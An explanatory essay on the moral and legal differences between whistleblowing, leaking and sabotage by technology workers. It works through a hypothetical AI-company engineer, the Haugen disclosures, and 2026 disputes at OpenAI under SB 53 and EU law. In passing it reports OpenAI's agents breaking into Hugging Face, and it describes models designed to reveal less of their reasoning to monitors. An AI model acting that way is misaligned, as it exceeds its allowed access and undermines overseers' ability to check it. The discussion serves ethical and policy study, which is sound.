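# Whistleblowing, leaking and sabotage by technology workers: how to judge the moral differences

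## The three acts and the terms used to judge them

Whistleblowing, leaking and sabotage are three ways for workers to act against an employer they believe is doing serious wrong. A whistleblower takes the evidence to someone with the power to examine and correct the wrong. A leaker gives confidential material to people who have no authority to receive it. A saboteur damages or disrupts the work itself. Delmas observed in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015) that ethicists had written much more about employees who report on companies than about people who disclose state secrets. The famous cases, however, involve state secrets. Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, passed more than 750,000 documents to the website WikiLeaks and received a 35-year prison sentence. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, exposed its mass surveillance and fled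 to Russia. Newspapers asked whether each was a traitor or a hero. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, calls such verdicts heedless and one-sided. They also combine separate questions about what the person did, on what grounds, and who was harmed.

### One worker, three courses of action

Suppose an engineer works for a company that trains AI models. Her team tests a new model before release and finds that it gives users effective help in attacking hospital computer networks. The law requires the company to send its test results to a regulator. The engineer later reads the results the company sent and sees that a manager has cut the finding.

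She could send the original results to the regulator, or to a board committee that can correct the filing. Either would be whistleblowing, which means disclosing evidence of suspected wrongdoing to a body inside or outside the organisation that has the authority to examine and correct it.

She could give the same documents to a newspaper. Leaking means releasing confidential material, without permission, to people who are not authorized to receive it, such as the press or the public. Because these documents show wrongdoing, hers would be a public-interest leak.

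Or she could ruin the model's files so that the company has nothing to release. That is sabotage, which means deliberately destroying, damaging or disrupting an organisation's work or systems from within. Her belief and motive may be the same in all three cases.

She could also leak the model itself. A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the program using them gives useful output. Unlike a document about the model, a copy of the weights lets anyone with enough computing hardware run the model without the monitoring that the company applies to its customers. They can also train it further, including to remove its refusals of dangerous requests. The weights are also poor evidence. An outside researcher could run the model and confirm that it helps with attacks on hospitals, but the engineer's test results would show this without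 releasing the model, and nothing in the weights shows that a manager altered a report.

### A disputed word

Writers on the subject do not agree about what whistleblowing is. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a narrow definition with six necessary elements:

1. an act of disclosure, meaning an intentional release of information;
2. an actor with present or past privileged access to an organisation's information;
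3. a subject, which is some wrongdoing that people are deliberately keeping from others;
4. a target, the organisation;
5. a recipient outside the organisation who could remedy the wrong;
6. an outcome, the entry of the disclosure into the public domain.

The engineer who writes to the regulator clearly meets Jubb's first five conditions, and meets the sixth if the matter becomes public. If she writes to the board committee, she fails the fifth, so Jubb would not count this as whistleblowing. Her motive does not matter to him, so she may loathe the manager and still qualify, provided she chose freely to disclose. Jubb describes whistleblowing as a public accusation that necessarily involves disloyalty to the organisation.

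In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities* (1980), the philosopher Sissela Bok described whistleblowers as people who sound an alarm from within the organisation where they work, to draw attention to neglect or abuses that threaten the public interest. Her later book *Secrets* treats whistleblowing as a form of dissent that includes an accusation. An engineer who argues in a meeting that the company tests its models too lightly is dissenting. When she reports that a particular result disappeared from a particular filing, she is also accusing somebody, who may have an innocent explanation. Delmas agrees that whistleblowing is dissent but doubts that accusation distinguishes whistleblowers from ordinary informers. Her counterexample is a Borges story in which a man, out of civic-mindedness, tells the police about a burglary that he and his gang are about to commit.

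The sharper disagreement is about the recipient. Boot counts reports within the organisation, to a supervisory authority and through the media as whistleblowing, and thinks the media cases raise the most ethical questions. *Whistleblowing*, a page of teaching material from Oxford University Press, offers a definition in which the recipient, internal or external, must be someone the worker is not authorised to contact. A complaint through an approved hotline would therefore not count. Delmas uses "government whistleblowing" to mean the unauthorised acquisition and disclosure of classified information, typically through a news outlet. It is illegal by definition, and she acknowledges that her definition does not match everyday usage.

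From here on, "leaking" means an unlawful disclosure to the press, whatever its content. It helps to have separate words for disclosures to regulators and to the press, because a regulator can demand the rest of the file, question the manager and order a correction, while newspaper readers cannot. Calling a disclosure a leak does not settle whether it was justified. Peter Buxtun, an employee of the US Public Health Service, filed two official protests about the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which government doctors left Black men with the disease untreated, and then gave the story to the *Washington Star*. That was a leak under this definition, though few people today would say he did wrong.

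### Where "sabotage" comes from

The word "sabotage" comes from *sabot*, French for a wooden shoe. In the best-known story of its origin, a striking weaver threw his shoe into a loom. Smith's *Sabotage* (1913), a pamphlet that circulated in the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW, a radical American union), gives this story and two others. One is that wooden shoes make their wearers slow and clumsy, and the other is that the word comes from slang for "putting the boots" to an employer. The economist Thorstein Veblen preferred the slow and clumsy version in *The Engineers and the Price System* (1921).

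French unions adopted sabotage as a recognised tactic in 1897, but the practice was older. Scottish workers called it "ca' canny", or go slow. In 1889 the Glasgow dockers struck for a ten per cent rise and lost after the employers brought in farm labourers to replace them. The employers praised the replacements, so the union told its members to return and work exactly as badly as the farm labourers had. Smith says the employers gave in after a few days. Flynn says it took a few months in *Sabotage*, which its online archive presents as a 1913 speech. Both wrote as advocates, so the speed of the victory is uncertain, but they agree that the dockers worked badly on purpose.

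In a text that Barney (2018) dates to 1916, the IWW organiser Elizabeth Gurley Flynn defined sabotage as the withdrawal of efficiency, by which she meant doing less work, doing it worse, or giving poorer service. She denied that it was physical violence. Veblen likewise held that violent obstruction was a minor part of sabotage, and blamed the word's sinister reputation on people and newspapers that wanted to discredit organised workers. He also applied the word to owners who run a factory below capacity to keep prices up. Barney, a communications scholar, agrees that the history of sabotage includes more than violence and destruction.

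These accounts need to be read with some caution. Flynn was defending a colleague, Frederic Sumner Boyd, whom a New Jersey court had convicted of advocating sabotage, so she had good reason to make sabotage sound mild. Smith's list of examples begins with damage to raw materials and includes putting machinery out of order. Sabotage in the early sense could therefore involve destruction but didn't have to. Later writers often keep only the destructive part. Martin (2001), in *Nonviolence versus Capitalism*, defines sabotage as purposeful action to damage, destroy or displace physical objects for a social objective.

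That definition is too narrow for software, as Martin's own example suggests. Deleting a computer file disturbs only a few atoms, but if the file is important enough, the deletion can matter more than blowing up a shipping terminal. The definition used here therefore includes disruption. An engineer who secretly trains a model badly while telling everyone the work is going well has committed sabotage, even though she has broken nothing.

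The old usage of "sabotage" also covered acts that would now be called whistleblowing or leaking. Flynn and Smith both praised what they called "open mouth" sabotage, which meant telling the truth. Flynn's example is a waiter who tells a customer that the lobster salad is rotten. Smith wanted seamen to speak up about ships with too few lifeboats, and in the same chapter he wanted workers to give away secret manufacturing methods that competitors were after. Today the seaman would be a whistleblower if he told a safety inspector and a leaker if he gave the ship's confidential records to a newspaper. The worker who gave a secret method to a rival firm would be a leaker who could not claim to be serving the public interest.

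Flynn declined to defend sabotage on moral grounds. She argued that the workers' belief that it was necessary was enough to make it moral. By "workers" she meant a class acting together in a struggle that she took to be permanent. Applied to one engineer, her argument would justify sabotage even if the engineer was wrong to think it necessary, and a moral judgment has to be able to identify that mistake.

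### Why confidentiality binds

The engineer has presumably signed an agreement to keep the company's secrets. Three things give that agreement moral weight beyond the legal penalty for breaking it.

The worker promised confidentiality, and the company gave her access because of that promise. Her role also requires discretion. Delmas, discussing officials, notes that on most accounts of professional ethics, an office places moral demands on its holder as long as the institution itself has some value. The role can therefore bind someone who made no promise. Snowden swore an oath to the Constitution and none to secrecy, but one could reasonably say that his job still obliged him to keep classified material secret. Other people also trust the worker. Colleagues speak frankly and share unfinished work because they expect it to stay private, and customers hand over their data on the same understanding.

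People who keep secrets for a living feel this last tie strongly. According to *Secrecy and National Security Whistleblowing*, security service officials come to base their pride and self-respect on being trusted, until the promise is almost part of their identity. The essay finds the same pressures in secret societies as different as the Mafia and the CIA. The feeling should therefore be treated with caution, since it evidently binds people just as tightly to organisations that don't deserve their silence.

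Breaking confidence is therefore a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it needs a justification but other considerations can outweigh the wrong. The duty to keep a confidence seems unlikely to be absolute. Delmas thinks it implausible that a freely made promise binds regardless of what was promised, and a promise to help hide a false safety report illustrates why. Other considerations can also outweigh loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on loyalty, the strength of a claim to loyalty depends on how much the association matters to the person and whether it is legitimate, and a loyal member may oppose what the organisation is doing within limits compatible with its good. This counts against Jubb's view that whistleblowing is disloyal by definition, since an engineer who takes the altered filing to the board may be helping the company.

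Delmas argues that the wrong in leaking state secrets lies in political vigilantism, her term for crossing the boundaries around those secrets to challenge how the state allocates or uses power. Her case doesn't rest on the leaker's promises or office. In a democracy, those boundaries have the authority of laws that elected representatives made. A company decides for itself what to mark confidential, so her argument applies only partly to an engineer who leaks company secrets. The case against the engineer has to depend more on the promise, the role and the trust of other people.

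### What a worker can do without any of the three

The engineer has other options, most of them lawful in most places. She can refuse to sign the altered report or to work on the release. She can resign, or join her colleagues in a strike. She can also argue for stricter testing, inside the company or in public, without revealing anything confidential. Countries differ over which strikes they permit, though, and an employment contract may restrict public criticism. The economist Albert Hirschman called trying to change an organisation from within "voice" and leaving it "exit".

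This report classes strikes among the alternatives, not as sabotage, because strikers announce that they have stopped working. The employer knows what is happening and can negotiate, hire replacements or wait. A worker who stays at her desk and quietly spoils the product denies the employer that knowledge. Veblen would have objected to this distinction. He called strikes and lockouts typical forms of sabotage and thought both legitimate in principle.

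These alternatives cannot get the missing test result to the regulator. Resignation may make that harder, since the engineer gives up her access and her standing to object. Still, an act that breaks a confidence or destroys work is harder to defend when a refusal would have been enough.

### The tests

Judging an act starts with its grounds, meaning how serious the wrong is, how good the evidence is, and whether lawful means remain. On the last of these, Delmas sets three conditions for disclosing state secrets. After the grounds, four tests apply to the act itself.

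- **Reversibility** is how far, how fast and at what cost people can undo the effects if the act proves to be a mistake.
- **Publicity** is whether the act and the reasons for it are open to others.
- **Accountability** is whether an identifiable person answers for the act to someone able to review it and impose consequences.
- **Third-party harm** is harm to anyone who is neither the worker nor the organisation accused, such as a hospital patient, a customer or a colleague who knew nothing.

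If forty engineers saw the altered report and any one of them could release the weights, the engineer who thinks most highly of the idea effectively decides for all of them, and that engineer is quite likely to have overrated it. Philosophers call the resulting excess of harmful acts the unilateralist's curse.

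## How to tell which of the three an act is

One episode can contain several acts. A worker might send ten documents to a regulator on Monday and the same ten to a reporter on Friday, and a single word for the whole affair would hide the difference. It is safer to take each item and each recipient separately and ask:

1. What did the worker pass on or alter?
2. Does it show wrongdoing?
3. Who received it?
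4. May that recipient receive it, and can the recipient act on it?
5. How much went beyond what the accusation needed?

The answers settle only what kind of act it was, not whether it was right.

### Working through the questions

The engineer who finds that a manager has cut a dangerous test result from the company's filing might send the original results to the regulator and then wipe the manager's version from the company's server. Sending the results is whistleblowing, but wiping the file is sabotage and also destroys evidence that the regulator would want. Copying a file leaves the company with everything it had, so copying alone is never sabotage. If she only opens a file she had no work reason to open, without changing it or passing it on, she may have broken an access rule, but she has committed none of the three acts.

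Most confidential documents show a plan, a price or a method, not wrongdoing. A document shows wrongdoing when it is evidence that someone broke a law or a duty, deceived people who relied on the company, or hid a serious danger. The altered filing clearly does. A design document showing that the next model will be harder to monitor is a less clear case, because there may be no rule against building such a model. A worker who gives it to a newspaper has leaked, but whether the leak is a public-interest one depends on whether it is wrong to take the risk of building that model, and people inside the same company can disagree about that.

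The questions about the recipient are the most useful for telling the three apart. A lawyer falls between a regulator and a newspaper, because a lawyer may hear the secret and give advice but can't correct the filing. Consulting one is therefore a step towards whistleblowing. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) gives a clear example of whistleblowing itself. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told both the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, that an image generator was producing graphic and violent content. Both reports were whistleblowing because either body could examine the matter, although Microsoft allegedly went on marketing the product without significant changes.

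Someone who receives a warning and can act on it may still refuse. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI about one such refusal in October 2026. Two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees had still taken their warning to people who could fix the problem. The refusal matters later, in judging whether they had grounds to go further.

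An employer or the law can permit someone to receive a document, and where the two conflict, the law takes precedence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* says that in July 2024 insiders complained about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements, which appeared to require staff to ask permission before raising concerns with regulators. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Even if it had, a report to a regulator would not have been a leak, because a company's contract with its staff does not override a regulator's legal authority to receive such reports.

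To prove her accusation, the engineer needs the original results, the version the company filed, and perhaps the emails that show who made the cut. Anything beyond that is surplus, including the prompts in the full test archive that got the model to help attack hospitals, and nearly all of the model's weights. If she sends the whole archive to the regulator, she has still blown the whistle, but she has to justify the surplus separately. If she sends it to a newspaper, the surplus is a leak with no public-interest claim of its own.

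### Motive and the employer's label

As Jubb held, a worker's motive has no bearing on whether she is a whistleblower. A grudge against her manager is a reason to check her evidence more carefully, but it doesn't change what she did. The preamble to the European Union's whistleblowing directive expressly treats the motives of the person reporting as irrelevant to protection. Purpose matters more under US trade-secret law, which protects a disclosure made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so a worker who also meant to help a competitor could lose the protection.

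Labels are weaker evidence than motives, because the people who apply them usually have a stake. Transformer notes that companies sometimes dispute whether a source is a whistleblower or a disgruntled employee. Critics of companies can be just as quick to apply labels. When news broke that OpenAI had parted with three researchers over confidential information, Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers." Common Dreams reported that OpenAI had not then identified the researchers, the information or the organisation that allegedly received it. Casar could not have known from that report, or from OpenAI's statement that the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information", whether anyone had disclosed wrongdoing.

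### Where the law draws its lines

Four measures matter most to a worker at an AI company in the United States or Europe. Each protects certain people when they speak to certain recipients.

| Measure | Status | Workers | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | In force since 2016 | Any individual, including contractors and consultants | Federal, state and local officials and lawyers, in confidence; courts, under seal |
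| EU Directive 2019/1937 | In force; applies to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | Employees, contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former staff | The organisation's own channel; a designated authority; the public, on conditions |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state Attorney General; federal authorities; a person with authority over the worker; another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem |
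| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill, introduced in May 2025 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | Federal regulators and law enforcement; Congress; people in the company who can investigate |

The trade-secret immunity would protect the engineer from a trade-secret claim if she reported in confidence to the regulator, because she suspects that the company broke a law requiring it to submit its results. The immunity would not itself forbid the company to dismiss her, and it does not protect a worker who goes to a newspaper or an outside safety organisation. It also requires a suspected violation of law. If the company had only promised in a blog post to publish its test results, she would have to find a law that the omission broke, perhaps one against deceiving investors. The statute also expressly excludes other unlawful conduct from the immunity, such as breaking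 into a system to get the material.

Europe's directive goes furthest towards protecting disclosure to the public, which is the last of its three tiers. Under the first two, workers can report inside the organisation or go straight to their country's designated authority, although governments are supposed to encourage internal reports where these can work. In either case the worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. The directive protects public disclosure if the worker has reported to the authority, with or without an internal report first, and has seen no appropriate action within the time allowed, normally three months and in justified cases six. It also protects public disclosure if the worker has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach presents an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that going to the authority would bring retaliation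 or achieve little, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence.

A public disclosure that meets these conditions is lawful, so it is not leaking in the sense used here, even if a reporter receives it. Sending the same documents to the same newspaper could therefore be a protected disclosure in Paris and a leak in San Francisco.

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends the directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive still does not cover a worker who reports a danger that breaks no rule, and the Act's duties take effect in stages, so a company cannot yet breach some of them. The directive leaves classified information to national law, and it does not protect a worker who committed a separate crime, such as hacking, to get the evidence. It protects disclosures that the worker reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach,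 which is close to the question about surplus.

SB 53 is the law written most directly for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It applies to frontier developers, which are companies that train models above a very high threshold of computing power. A worker must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which a model does one of a few listed things. These include giving expert help with biological and nuclear weapons, and carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. Helping a human attack a hospital's network may not be on the list. The engineer would then have to rely on the altered filing as a breach of the Act,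 if the Act required that filing.

Her job matters too, because she tests models for danger and so probably counts as a covered employee. A programmer on another team who came across the same filing probably doesn't, and a contractor doesn't. Transformer notes that SB 53 lacks the broader definition of employees in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, and sets a higher threshold for the information it protects. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, fills part of the gap by protecting any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a government agency or a superior. The two laws still don't protect contractors, ordinary employees who see a danger that breaks no law, or anyone who takes a concern to the press or an outside research group.

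The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close part of that gap nationwide. It would protect workers who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger breaks no law. It would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. OpenAI staff raised that concern with the company's leaders and board over several years, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers, but Cortese and colleagues thought in August 2025 that Congress was unlikely to act quickly. If the bill does not pass before the current session ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passes, it will not protect disclosures to the press.

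None of these measures protects sabotage, whatever the saboteur had discovered.

### Frances Haugen's two disclosures

Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, left in 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing stories from them that September. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, alleging that Facebook had misled investors. Congress received redacted copies, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee in October.

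Frances Haugen disclosed internal Facebook documents but altered nothing, so she did not commit sabotage. Some of the strongest evidence of wrongdoing was in documents that showed a gap between what Facebook knew and what it said publicly. For example, the company had said that its rules applied to everyone, while an internal programme exempted many prominent users from some of them. Facebook replied that the coverage misrepresented its research. A reader could accept that about some of the studies and still think that the documents on exempted users showed a deception.

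Haugen's complaints to the SEC were whistleblowing, because the SEC is authorized to receive such documents, can demand more, and can bring a case. Her disclosure to Congress was also whistleblowing on most readings. Congress can summon witnesses and change the law, although it can't order a company to correct a particular statement to investors. The *Journal* had no authority to receive the papers or to make Facebook do anything, so her disclosure to it was a leak. It was a public-interest leak to the extent that the papers showed wrongdoing.

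People usually call Haugen a whistleblower without separating her complaint to the SEC from her disclosures to the press. The word fits the whole public story only if whistleblowing includes giving documents to reporters. The trade-secret immunity would cover a page submitted in a confidential complaint to the SEC, but not the same page given to a reporter. The amount of material she collected needs a separate justification. A complaint about statements to investors requires those statements and the research that contradicts them, but not the names of junior staff who commented on a draft. The redactions in the copies for Congress removed some of this unnecessary material.

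### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The fullest account is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* article republished by the Hindustan Times. The three had raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and researchers read those steps for signs of misbehaviour. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Balesni said that investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the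 nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' messages with him.

OpenAI has given only general reasons for firing the three safety researchers. In a 9 October statement printed in the Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company's research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public, but did not specify it. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, a private messaging app, but that this was not the sole reason for the firings.

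The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and also from one another:

- **Korbak** was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. According to his post, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes, OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job, and he believes that his warnings about monitoring cost him his position.
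- **Balesni** said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He says that he had authorisation to speak with Greenblatt and sent him a proposal on monitoring without company secrets in it. The researchers' open letter, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported, likewise maintains that he removed sensitive details before sharing materials.
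- **Wang** said OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. By her account she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and shared its contents with nobody. The spokeswoman said that the company had no problem with the access itself.

All three deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak of confidential information to The Information.

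If Balesni's account is right, he neither leaked nor blew the whistle, because he sent an authorised recipient a policy proposal that contained no secrets and accused nobody. Korbak's case depends on what he sent. If he gave METR material that it was entitled to see, but through the wrong app, he would have broken a rule about channels without leaking, because the recipient was authorised. If he sent material outside METR's remit, that would be a leak even if METR is trustworthy. Wang's account contains no recipient, so there is no disclosure to classify. All three had argued for a different policy, Korbak and Balesni inside the company. That is dissent, and being treated badly for it does not make someone a whistleblower.

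These answers would change if OpenAI's undisclosed findings showed that someone had confidential material they had no right to. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, rightly says that the company's first statement was compatible both with a pretext for firing whistleblowers and with misconduct that would have left OpenAI no choice. He also reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers. Their suspicion rests on OpenAI's record with earlier critics, which is a reason to demand details from the company but cannot replace those details.

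In their letter of 29 October, Casar and other House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers" but asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. The legal position depends on the same facts. SB 53 might apply if OpenAI punished any of them for warning a superior about a catastrophic risk, but it would give them little help if the company punished them for talking to METR or Greenblatt, since neither is a listed recipient.

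### When outsiders have official access

Outside evaluators are becoming harder to classify. Confidential material that reached them without special permission used to count as a leak because they worked for someone else. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, the Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic told its employees to share information with them, except for certain categories, including the internal designs of its models. OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood assessed its safety systems from inside. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share.

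Under an arrangement like Anthropic's, an employee who shows a METR evaluator a worrying test result is doing what the company asked, but showing the same evaluator a model's architecture would exceed that permission and be a leak by the definition used here. Authorisation therefore depends on the person, the subject and the purpose together. This can be hard to follow in practice when one person has several roles. Greenblatt was the chief scientist of one nonprofit, a contractor for another on the Hugging Face investigation, and the author of a proposal about how the whole industry should build its models. A document that he could properly read in the second role might have been off limits in the others.

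Access also does not give an evaluator authority. An evaluator can examine a problem and report it, but telling the evaluator is not yet whistleblowing unless the agreement lets it require a correction or take the matter to someone who can. The company can narrow or end an evaluator's access, but it cannot withdraw a regulator's powers. The written terms therefore matter to staff as well as to evaluators. The dismissed researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess what is allowed. Whatever the truth about the researchers' own conduct, workers cannot reliably avoid leaking if they cannot find out who is authorised.

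### Espionage and the recorder in the conference room

Espionage means secretly obtaining confidential information for the benefit of a rival or a foreign power. Like a leak, it gives secrets to unauthorised people, but a spy makes no accusation that anyone could investigate and usually needs to keep the owner from finding out. In January 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

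The legal boundary is less clear than the moral one. The US economic espionage statute, 18 U.S.C. 1831, covers a person who takes a trade secret intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Someone who posted a model's weights online for idealistic reasons would know that foreign governments could download them too, and a prosecutor could at least argue that this knowledge satisfies the statute.

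A case at OpenAI shows why the recipient has to be identified before the act is labelled. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company's security team found a thumb-size recorder plugged in behind a television in an executive conference room. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. He is charged with illegally intercepting oral communications and has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

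Alfozan is a Saudi national, and officials quickly began to speak of foreign threats. The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) reported that prosecutors alleged in a 23 November filing that he had dozens of recordings of meetings at OpenAI, many touching on possible trade secrets, and that he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he made them. The week before, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. He denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. On 24 November a judge agreed to release him on a $1 million bond and said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* gives his trial date as 20 January,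 though the defence plans to seek a delay.

These are still allegations. The charge concerns how he obtained the recordings and names no recipient, so proving it would not show that he gave them to anyone. An interception with no recipient is neither a leak nor whistleblowing, and it isn't espionage either without proof that he meant the recordings for a rival or a foreign power. If an engineer had bugged the same room to catch executives hiding a danger and taken the recording straight to a regulator, the disclosure would have been whistleblowing, but the bugging would still have been a crime.

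## What grounds each act needs before it can be justified

An engineer who knows whether she is about to blow the whistle, leak or commit sabotage still has to ask whether her grounds are good enough. Philosophers have mostly debated the three acts separately, using different cases: unsafe products for whistleblowing, state secrets for leaking, and pipelines and whaling ships for sabotage. None of these debates began with a company that trains AI models, and some of the conditions philosophers set for justifying each act fit such a company badly.

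### When a worker may speak and when she must

The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the conditions that The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* treats as the standard framework in business ethics. In the wording that Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes, they are a rule of thumb for engineers and other workers in large corporations who want to go public about an unsafe product. De George thinks a worker may go public if:

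1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. she has told her superiors about her concerns;
3. her immediate superiors have not satisfied her, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has a duty to go public if two more conditions hold:

4. she has documents that would persuade a reasonable and impartial person that she is right and the company is wrong;
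5. strong evidence suggests that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The engineer whose manager cut the test result probably meets the first condition, since the model helps people attack hospital networks. If she takes the matter to her superiors and then to the board, and nobody acts, she may go public. The original results and the altered filing together satisfy the fourth condition. The fifth is harder because a newspaper story might make the company postpone the release, or the company might deny the story and release the model on schedule. If she has no strong evidence either way, De George allows her to go public but does not oblige her to.

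De George was writing about going public, and most disclosures to the press count as leaks in the sense used here. A report to a regulator needs weaker grounds, because the regulator can check the claim before the public hears it. The engineer should not have to work her way up to the board before telling a regulator that it has received a false filing.

His list also has a gap, because it requires evidence only for a duty to go public. Read literally, it permits a worker with a serious fear and no documents to go public once the board has rejected her complaint. In *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, Kumar and Santoro, who write mainly about government secrets, hold that a disclosure is permissible only if the person believes the information and has evidence that could pass a fact-check. Their stricter rule is better for accusations in the press, which can ruin an innocent manager before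 anyone investigates.

Later versions of the conditions relax some of De George's demands. In TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a worker has to use only as many internal procedures as are reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. She also needs good reason to believe that speaking out will probably prevent the harm without unreasonable sacrifice, whereas De George required strong evidence that it would. Both changes help a worker whose company plans to release a model in three days but whose board doesn't meet until next month.

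### Davis's alternative: complicity

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks it is a mistake to base the duty to blow the whistle on preventing harm. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists his three objections as the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

The paradox of burden concerns how much the duty demands of whistleblowers. People generally accept a duty to prevent harm to strangers when they can do so with little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often lose their jobs and sometimes their careers. A duty to prevent harm does not easily explain why anyone should have to give up so much.

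Missing harm refers to cases where the disclosure protects nobody from injury. Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster. The space shuttle had already broken up, killing its crew of seven, so his testimony could not save them. It could help prevent a false record of why they died, but a false record is a harm only in a stretched sense of the word.

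Whistleblowers often fail to stop the wrong they report, and may have had good reason to expect to fail. If so, they had no duty to speak under De George's fifth condition. Davis finds this hard to reconcile with what people believe about the whistleblowers they admire.

Davis points out that whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they expose. In a passage that Oxford University Press's teaching page quotes, he suggests their obligation may "derive from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his account, a worker must reveal what she has learned through her job if she joined the organisation voluntarily, believes correctly and with good reason that it is doing serious moral wrong, and will contribute to that wrong through her own work unless she speaks.

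The two accounts can give different answers about the same filing. Suppose the company quietly fixes the model before releasing it but never corrects what it told the regulator. De George's conditions give the engineer no duty, because no hospital is in danger any more. Davis's account does give her a duty, because she ran the tests and the company is using her work to deceive a public authority. Now suppose that someone who maintains the payroll software comes across the altered filing while the model is still dangerous. Davis's account gives him no duty, because his work contributes nothing to the deception. That seems wrong, because a phone call from him might prevent harm to patients.

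Kline defends the older account. He argues that the supposed paradoxes come from misunderstanding it, or from misreading cases such as *Challenger* and the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. His main objection is that complicity cannot explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure may damage the company's reputation and cause its workers to lose their jobs. The public does this because it benefits from the information, regardless of what the worker's conscience requires of her.

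Kline's objection is a good one if complicity is meant to be the only ground for a duty to speak. But the public's reason for protecting a worker need not be the worker's reason for speaking, and it seems more plausible that either ground can create a duty. The grounds differ in what, other than speaking, would satisfy that duty. A worker who only wants to stop contributing to a wrong can sometimes do so by refusing the task or resigning. Neither would be enough for the engineer once her results are part of a false filing, because they will stay there after she leaves.

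### Leaking as political vigilantism

Some defenders of secrecy would say that an official should not weigh the reasons for a leak. The philosopher Joseph Raz called a duty "exclusionary" if it gives a person a reason to disregard the considerations against it. If secrecy is such a duty, an official who finds an abuse should not ask whether it is serious enough to disclose.

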